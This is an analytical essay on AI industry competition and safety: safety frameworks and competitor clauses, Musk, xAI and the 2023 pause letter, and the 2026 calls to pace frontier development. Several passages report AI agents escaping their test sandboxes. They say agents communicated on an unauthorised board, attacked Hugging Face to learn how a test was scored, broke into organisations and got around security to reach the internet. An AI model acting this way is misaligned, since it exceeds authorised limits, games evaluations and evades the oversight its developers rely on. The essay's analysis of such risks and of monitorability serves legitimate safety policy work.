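| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | It relies on its own judgement |
| Meta, February 2025 | It can treat its model as below the critical threshold |
| xAI, June 2026 | Nothing changes, because its rules for accepting risk don't mention rivals |

### The case against matching a careless rival

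A company that wants to relax its protections because of a rival has to know what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger set of protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It would presumably know even less about a rival's model.

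Even if a developer is right that a rival's model is riskier, that might not justify lowering its own protections. Doing so leaves the danger of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. A terrorist might try a famous model first, not realising that a little-known one would be more helpful. If the famous model's developer has relaxed its protections to match, the attack becomes more likely.

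Accidents are a clearer problem, because they increase with the number of people exposed. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault will harm a second group of users. The risk of losing control also increases with the number of models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%.

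Small changes can also add up. If six developers each relax their protections enough to add 5% to the original level of risk, the total rises by 30%, though each can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would still let it lower its protections to just above those of the least careful company. Williams and colleagues also warn that if a company recognised a danger, protected against it and later weakened the protection, it would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

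The companies' argument is strongest when attackers already know of an open-weight model without protections and can easily run it, because another company's strict refusals would then do little to stop them. The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, but OpenAI's clause applies to every kind of danger its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself.

### Testing time and system cards

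In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it could now build and release better models more often and therefore needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as trials by human experts or laboratory studies, happens when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests of its models from three months to six. According to Anthropic (2026), the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Its most recent tests had finished three days late, and some had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though the company considered the risk minimal. A six-month interval may well produce better tests, but the leader on Epoch AI's index would typically change three or four times between rounds.

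xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says that evaluations must come before any public release. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion that its risks were acceptable. Such rules save time on minor updates, but a developer in a hurry has a reason to call an update minor.

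These policies set minimum requirements and don't show how many days or people a developer devoted to testing a particular model. To tell whether competition has cut safety effort, researchers would need those figures for successive models, adjusted for testing work that is now automated.

System cards, in which developers report a model's capabilities, tests and risks, are easier to check because outsiders can see when they are published. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies were among the leaders at the time, so these lapses weren't limited to developers that had fallen far behind.

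Developers' safety commitments leave them some discretion over which models to cover and what to publish. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results for "major deployments", and its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about which models its framework covers. In 2025 xAI said only that it "may" publish several kinds of safety information.

### Safety scores and race position

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies on safety in six areas. In its latest report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company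 DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed, and Mistral came last.

If falling behind made developers careless, the companies with the weakest models should have the worst safety scores. Some results fit this pattern. Anthropic ranked first that July on both the Artificial Analysis index and safety, while DeepSeek and Mistral trailed on both. xAI was an exception, because it failed the safety index even though weeks later, on 1 September, its best model was about as far behind Anthropic's as OpenAI's was. Meta moved up the safety ranking without leading the race.

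Even a strong pattern would have several possible explanations. A front-runner earns more, so it can pay more people to run tests and write reports. Able researchers may prefer a company that is both careful and successful. A company's founders may also have cared more about safety from the beginning, whatever its later position. The comparison includes too few companies to separate these explanations statistically.

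The grades also depend on which practices earn credit in the index. Anthropic earned its grade partly through its transparency and its comparatively established framework, five months after it dropped the pledge to pause. A company can therefore weaken its most demanding promise and still lead the index if it remains more open than the others.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management, including practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores measure the quality of the promises, so they don't show whether a company follows its framework or how thoroughly it tests its models.

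Evidence on whether companies keep their promises is limited and comes partly from the companies themselves. Anthropic's list of missed requirements, which includes a three-day delay, is unusually specific, but Anthropic chose what to look for and judged how serious each miss was. Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether it followed its main procedures but doesn't assess whether the results were safe.

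### What staff can say

Staff may notice a missing test long before outsiders do, so a developer that skips safety work has a reason to keep them quiet. It can do this with a non-disparagement agreement, in which an employee promises not to criticise the company. Anthropic's policy rules out using these agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also allows them to disclose that an agreement contains a non-disparagement clause.

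Anthropic lets staff report violations of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. A report about the official in charge of the policy also goes to a board member. In March 2026 the company published rules letting employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible breaches of its framework and request a summary of a model's test results. In its 2025 framework, xAI promised protection from retaliation for anonymous reports and said staff could warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

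Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all employees who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some information had become too sensitive to share widely. The change may be a sensible protection against spies, but it also leaves fewer employees able to notice and report a problem in the removed passages.

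Some staff have spoken publicly about the race. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving his research job at Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He believed they were racing to build systems that people might be unable to control.

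Coxon gave up a job, which makes his statement more credible. But in the remarks Axios quoted, he discusses the race as a whole and doesn't name any test that Anthropic skipped. One resignation also can't show that competition is driving safety researchers out. That would require comparing their departure rate with that of their colleagues in other jobs, before and after the race intensified.

People who stayed had similar fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the problem well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. Both men kept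 working at their companies, so the companies tolerated at least this much criticism, though senior people probably have more freedom to speak than junior ones.

### How good practice spreads

Competition may also reward safety. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company with a good reputation might attract customers, partners and skilled staff. It might also be better prepared for regulation and suffer less damage to its reputation after an accident. These benefits are plausible, but their size is uncertain. Anthropic had both the highest safety grade and the top-ranked model in July 2026, so its success with customers doesn't show how much they valued safety or performance.

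There is better evidence that developers copy one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that two of its new kinds of report paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. xAI's 2026 definition of harmful manipulation matches Google DeepMind's almost word for word. METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

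Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection against one of the main dangers if that protection is significantly better than its own and Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This should help cheap improvements spread, but competitive pressure is greatest when improvements are expensive.

Developers may also copy each other's exceptions. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind and Meta published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI published its own in April. This order is consistent with copying, but each company might have reached the idea independently under similar pressure.

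Voluntary practices can also become law, and then a company can no longer drop them to keep up with a rival. According to GovAI, safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older framework, which it says it will keep for practices that go beyond its legal obligations.

Companies don't always welcome stricter laws. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, to require outside audits. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Both may be true, since a company can adopt voluntary safeguards while opposing legal requirements that it couldn't later drop.

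### Whether competition was the cause

Several developers loosened their safety requirements as competition intensified, but any of several other factors could have led them to do so on its own. Anthropic also said that fixed lists of protections had proved too rigid and that the science of testing wasn't mature enough for some of its earlier rules. New laws led companies to rewrite their frameworks, and the models changed too.

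A company's own explanation can't settle the matter either. Anthropic cited the risk that others would race ahead, which reflects better on the company than saying that a promise had become expensive. Other companies may instead have reason not to mention competition. Williams and colleagues found that none of the six frameworks openly cited competitive disadvantage as a reason for its clause, though protections cost time and money.

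OpenAI paused parts of its frontier training in the summer of 2026, after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was apparently serious enough to outweigh competitive pressure for a time. If that pressure were the main cause of changes in safety practices, developers should rarely slow down while rivals are close.

Many experts believe that the pressure is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. On average, the experts put the chance that competition leads to a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) within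 five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments carry on as they are. These forecasts come from people who had watched the same companies change the same policies, so they add little independent evidence about why any company did so.

Internal records could provide evidence that competition caused a developer to change its safety practices. If a developer had planned six weeks of tests and cut them to two weeks in the days after a rival announced a new model, with no change in its own model or the tests, it would be hard to rule out competition as the cause.

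## Elon Musk's warnings, the 2023 pause letter and xAI

Elon Musk has left a fuller record of calling for restraint while behind his competitors than any other head of an AI company. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In March 2023, he incorporated his own AI company and signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. He sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made public years of emails in which the founders discussed Google, money and the danger of AI.

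### A counterweight to Google

Musk had been warning publicly about AI since 2014, when he had no AI company. In April 2026 he testified against OpenAI that he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about the danger and had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone else had ever described the meeting that way. Emails from the time are better evidence than the testimony because they weren't written for a jury.

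In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he saw almost no way to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages from the court record and OpenAI's posts. The surviving messages are a selection, because the two sides were arguing a case.

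A month later Altman proposed a structure for the new laboratory and a letter on regulation. He planned to wait until the laboratory was running before publishing the letter, with a line about the constraints the world needed "now that we are doing this". Musk agreed to all of it. So eight years before the pause letter, the founders planned to enter the race before asking for rules. Nothing in the email suggests, though, that Altman wanted the rules in order to slow Google down.

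Musk sounds frightened in his private messages. In February 2016 he told his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He was answering a question about salaries in private, so he probably meant it. But he feared a particular winner. Armstrong and colleagues called this enmity in their 2013 model and found that it makes a race more dangerous, as adding another team usually does. Musk could therefore sincerely fear the outcome of the race and still make it riskier by entering.

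The emails also show how useful the mission was for hiring. Brockman wrote in November 2015 that talking about humanity winning, instead of any one company, was the best way to become a leading research institution. About two weeks later Musk called attracting top talent the "whole point" of the launch announcement. In January 2018 Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and wrote that OpenAI could keep it by trying to remain a non-profit and putting more effort into safety. In the same message he wrote that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. Brockman seems to have both believed in safety and seen it as a competitive asset.

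### Money and control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more computing power and money to pay for it. They discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew, and called that the least he would be comfortable with.

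A week later Brockman and a fourth founder, Ilya Sutskever, objected in writing that the plan could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI aimed partly to prevent such a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so they saw no sense in making one possible under Musk. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

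The other founders' motives look mixed as well. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in their message that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions. They asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. In private notes from the period that OpenAI later published, the writer, apparently Brockman, concluded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. OpenAI commented that they would have accepted the non-profit if it could have raised enough money.

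When Musk left OpenAI, he complained that it was losing to Google. At the end of January 2018, after seeing a chart of conference papers that Google dominated, he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he endorsed a suggestion to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, as its only hope of competing. He left the board in February. According to OpenAI, as reported in Entrepreneur, he planned to build a competitor within Tesla. In December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of dollars a year.

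Musk did not accuse OpenAI of carelessness in any of these emails, or in October 2022, when he called it a "bait and switch" that the organisation he had funded was now worth $20 billion. Altman reminded him that OpenAI had offered him shares and he had turned them down.

### The letter and the new company

Musk registered X.AI in Nevada with himself as its only director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. Within weeks, his name was near the top of the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

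| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Publication date on the letter |
| 29 March | First press reports of the letter, with Musk among the signatories |
| April | Journalists find the Nevada filing |
| 22 September | Earliest end of a pause that began on the letter's date |
| November | xAI releases its first model, Grok |

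Few companies would have had to pause, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to "a very small pool". OpenAI had the most to lose because GPT-4 was the strongest model available. A newcomer could hire researchers, buy chips and train anything up to GPT-4's level without breaking the letter's terms, and Musk was apparently doing so. In April, Silicon Republic relayed a report that he had recently bought 10,000 graphics processors for one of Twitter's data centres.

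A full six-month pause could therefore have brought xAI up to six months closer to the leading developers. xAI would still have been behind, because Grok was weaker than GPT-4 when it came out in November. The limit wouldn't have affected any model that xAI released that year.

The letter didn't mention X.AI. A copy that the Future of Life Institute produced on 5 May, weeks after the press had found the filing, still lists Musk as the chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who also ran AI companies that were behind OpenAI, signed under their companies' names, Stability AI and Conjecture. At the trial, Savitt asked Musk why he hadn't disclosed his own company. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed, according to the live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. His answer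 is close to a definition of cheap talk. The blog puts the signature before the incorporation, but the date on the filing shows that the company came first.

The letter's timing suited xAI better than its terms did. The terms included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm, all of which would have applied to xAI as it grew. Someone who wanted only to delay OpenAI would not have needed them. But such rules would take years to pass, and Musk gave up nothing by signing a request for them.

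Many of the signatories had no competitive reason to sign. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Anh Han, who later helped to run the race experiments with people and language models, also signed. So did three research scientists at DeepMind, even though their employer might have had to pause its work. These signatures are evidence that informed people took the danger seriously, including some who had a competitive reason not to sign. They don't explain why Musk signed, since someone with a selfish motive could sign the same letter as people who were sincere.

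### What the letter achieved

No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter. GPT-4's long stay at the top of Epoch AI's index does not show that developers held back, because the index covers only released models, and the model that displaced GPT-4 must have been in development for months beforehand.

The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023), 27,565 by 5 May and 31,810 later. In September 2025 the institute published a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. The letter may have made it easier to ask for a ban, though fear of AI also grew for other reasons as the models improved.

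The letter's effect on companies is harder to establish. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, the month the pause would have ended, and several governments have since required some of the disclosure the letter asked for. There is no evidence that the letter caused either.

There is also no sign that xAI gained anything from the letter. The main potential benefit was time, but no rival paused. Nobody has documented that the letter brought xAI recruits or customers, and the press soon made the connection embarrassing. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported that Musk had founded the company despite his recent call for a pause.

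There is better evidence that xAI gained from OpenAI's progress. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) reported that Musk seemed to admit under cross-examination that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, or trained its own model on their output. OpenAI suggested that this broke its terms of service.

### The lawsuit

Musk also sued OpenAI, which can slow a rival more directly than a letter can. He accused the company of abandoning its promise to remain a non-profit, and asked for up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of its conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI replied in March 2024 that he had "started a competitor, and then sued us" once it was making progress without him, according to Fortune (2024).

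In February 2025, with the case under way, Musk, xAI and a group of investors offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion. Their letter required access to OpenAI's books, records and some of its staff, Fortune (2025) reported. Buyers normally ask for this, but here it would have given one AI developer inside information about another. Musk had also asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance the bid, according to a court filing that Fortune (2025) described.

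At the trial, Musk said that humanity's survival depended on profit-seekers not controlling AI, as Axios reported. He later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told his lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described, according to WTOP News' *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company's evolution* (2026). She then told both sides to leave the dangers of AI out of the trial, so the jury did not consider whether his warnings were true.

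Savitt didn't dispute the dangers either, but he suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. Musk said xAI had a "very small market share" and was only "technically" a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*. If the court had broken up OpenAI, xAI would probably have gained little immediately, because most of OpenAI's customers would have gone to larger companies, though a trailing developer might still want fewer competitors ahead of it.

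The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours, because he had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explains that the jury answered only questions about dates and did not rule on the allegations. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* quotes Savitt as saying that the finding confirmed "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", which goes well beyond what the jury decided.

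The jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before deadlines that fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). If so, he could have sued before he founded an AI company to compete with OpenAI, but he sued only afterward. Musk said he hadn't understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023.

He announced an appeal after the verdict. In June, a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, ruling that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to take them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By July, xAI had appealed that decision too.

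### How careful xAI has been

The letter that Musk signed asked developers to agree on rules that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", with independent experts checking compliance. xAI's own standards have been far lower. In 2025 it set a loose limit on dishonesty, which it then replaced with a vaguer test of "acceptable" risk. The institute that published the letter now gives xAI a failing grade for safety.

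xAI has also released models faster as it has caught up. Grok 2 came about nine months after the first Grok, Grok 3 six months after that, and Grok 4 less than five months later, in July 2025. The company published Grok 4's model card, its name for a system card, only in August. When Savitt asked Musk about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the same kind of document, he smiled and asked why it would be a card.

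Grok has already posted racist messages, made sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children, as Axios noted during the trial. In June 2026 a former engineer sued xAI, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If his allegation is true, xAI broke at least the spirit of its 2025 framework, in which it promised not to retaliate against staff who reported problems anonymously.

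### Strategic, sincere or both

The argument that Musk acted strategically starts with the order of events in March 2023. He had a company that would benefit from a pause, didn't mention it, and didn't delay it while he asked others to wait. His earlier conduct also fits this argument. He tried to get control of OpenAI, left when he couldn't, and publicly objected to its pursuit of profit before starting a for-profit company himself.

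The case that Musk was sincere rests on what he did before he had an AI company to promote. He was afraid of AI in 2014, and still was in 2016, in messages he didn't expect the public to read. He gave OpenAI $38 million, much less than the $1 billion he had promised to help raise, and later declined shares in it. Few people spend that much on a danger they have invented. Someone with these fears would probably have signed the letter even without a company. If so, his interest in X.AI doesn't explain why he signed, though it may well explain why he kept quiet about the company.

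Most of the record also fits a combination of the two readings, in which Musk believes that AI is extremely dangerous and that he is the right person to control it. Someone who believed this would warn everyone, demand control of the laboratory he funded, ask his rivals to stop, and build a competitor when they didn't. He could do all of this sincerely while serving his own interests at every step. Brockman and Sutskever came close to this reading in 2017, when they told Musk that he said he didn't want to control AGI but had negotiated as if control mattered enormously to him.

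xAI's safety record is the hardest part to reconcile with that belief. Being behind can explain why a worried founder builds quickly, and Musk could reply that a slower xAI would simply leave the field to Google and OpenAI. It doesn't explain why his company would be less careful than the rivals he considers reckless, unless he thinks that his being in charge is itself the main protection.

In July 2026, Musk proposed that rival developers review each other's models. This is more demanding than the 2023 pause letter because xAI would have to open its own models to inspection. xAI could also benefit, since a trailing developer has more to learn from a leader's unreleased model than the leader has to learn from the trailing developer's. Independent evaluators could provide much of the same protection without passing secrets between competitors, though the companies' own engineers may be better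 at finding faults.

In September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace itself, Musk responded with "Dario is right". Like his signature in 2023, the endorsement required no sacrifice from him, but this time he already had a large AI company whose training he could slow and whose models he could open to inspectors.

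## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development

The essay that Musk endorsed was one of several calls for restraint between June and November 2026, beginning with Anthropic's request for a global pause mechanism. Most came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were at or near the front throughout and also slowed some of their own work. The calls therefore don't fit the suspicion that safety talk is mainly a way for trailing developers to catch up, though they might still help a front-runner stay ahead.

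### Break-ins during tests

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had swapped more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

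These incidents gave both companies a reason to talk about safety that was unrelated to their position in the race. They also gave both a reason to present the problem as industry-wide, because a rule for all developers would embarrass them less than a fault of their own.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He took the phrase in his title from the employees' petition of that summer. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about June, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that its progress could outpace people's ability to control it.

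His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every developer to act as if it had been the one attacked.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the steps that would slow development depended on other companies and governments.

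Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was unusually open about what the leaders would keep. Anthropic and OpenAI were then tied for first on the Intelligence Index. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote that those two companies dominated the frontier and doubted that the others would catch up.

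Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. His promise matched the one step Anthropic had already taken. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also expressed support for pacing the industry. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts.

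On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, which is probably why companies with such different views could all sign it. Two weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had implied that the industry had no need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

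### The statements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation. He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself, and pace frontier development in general. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the law would let regulators block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if they judged the risks unacceptable.

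The speed limit is the most original part of the proposal. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. A company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on more capable models, and an agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

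If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait keeps its newest model out of capability research for a little under a quarter of the time. With a 60-day wait, the developer would always have to use a model one generation older for this research, because the next model would be ready by the time the wait ended. Anthropic is therefore asking for a law that is much stricter than its own practice. That is consistent with fearing it would lose ground if it alone waited longer, but its 14-day rule is weak evidence that it would welcome a 60-day one.

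Altman and Greg Brockman published their own statement later the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with the limits rising as safety techniques improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity and other tests to locate those thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It equals exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

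Perplexity is easy to calculate and harder to dispute than a judgement of whether a model is "dangerous". But companies would need a common unit, because they split text into tokens differently, and test passages that no model had seen in training. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a threshold that relied heavily on perplexity would miss those gains.

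OpenAI wants the safeguards for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can observe what a model is doing. Developers now rely partly on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Brockman said this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI was second on the Intelligence Index that month, and parts of its statement suited a company in that position, such as its preference for an industry in which many companies succeed over a race with one winner. However, OpenAI would also have had to obey the limits it proposed, and it published its own perplexity figures over time despite their value to competitors. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced a post in which Altman called the plan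 a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Without those details, it is unclear which developer the limits would hurt most.

### What the companies gave up

A company gives up little by asking for a law. Both companies also paused some of their own work, although none of these pauses took existing products off the market.

| Restraint in 2026 | What continued | What outsiders can check |
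|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks in August | Sales, and preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra | The launch date, 3 September |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | Sales of existing models | That GPT-6.2 came out within two months |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | That the release didn't happen |
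| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models in November | Sales of current models, including Fable 5.2 | Whether new models appear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Sales and other research | Very little without inside access |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Capability research with older models | Very little without inside access |

OpenAI's pauses followed failures. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the August pause came after the Hugging Face attack, and the September one after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal.

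A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems has good commercial reasons to stop and repair its security, so the pauses are weaker evidence of concern for humanity than unprompted ones would be. Brockman said OpenAI also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. The company wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" but did not estimate it.

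Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads.

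Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. A delay of that length may also set a developer back further than it would have a year ago. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, the company now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks then.

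But Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of progress, because it could still improve its current models, prepare better training data, and use the spare computing power to serve customers. The pause on general releases was also well timed commercially, since Fable 5.2 had gone on sale only three weeks before the announcement. Moving senior staff is perhaps the most convincing sacrifice, because those people can't work on capabilities and security at once, and many colleagues would notice if the company hadn't moved them.

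The delay is hard to check because outsiders can't see when a training run begins and don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready in November. Embedded evaluators could find out, but Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies had promised, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

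### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of damaging start-ups by encouraging states to pass laws. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued more fully that incumbents would shape rules written for companies with large legal teams, and that those rules would shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei had written pages on how to align AI but none on how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it, Freedom Bunker reports.

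The first part of this argument has some merit, because the fixed costs of compliance burden newcomers most. But the law would cover only frontier developers. A start-up that builds video tools would be exempt unless it began to train frontier models. By then it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and an audit would cost little by comparison.

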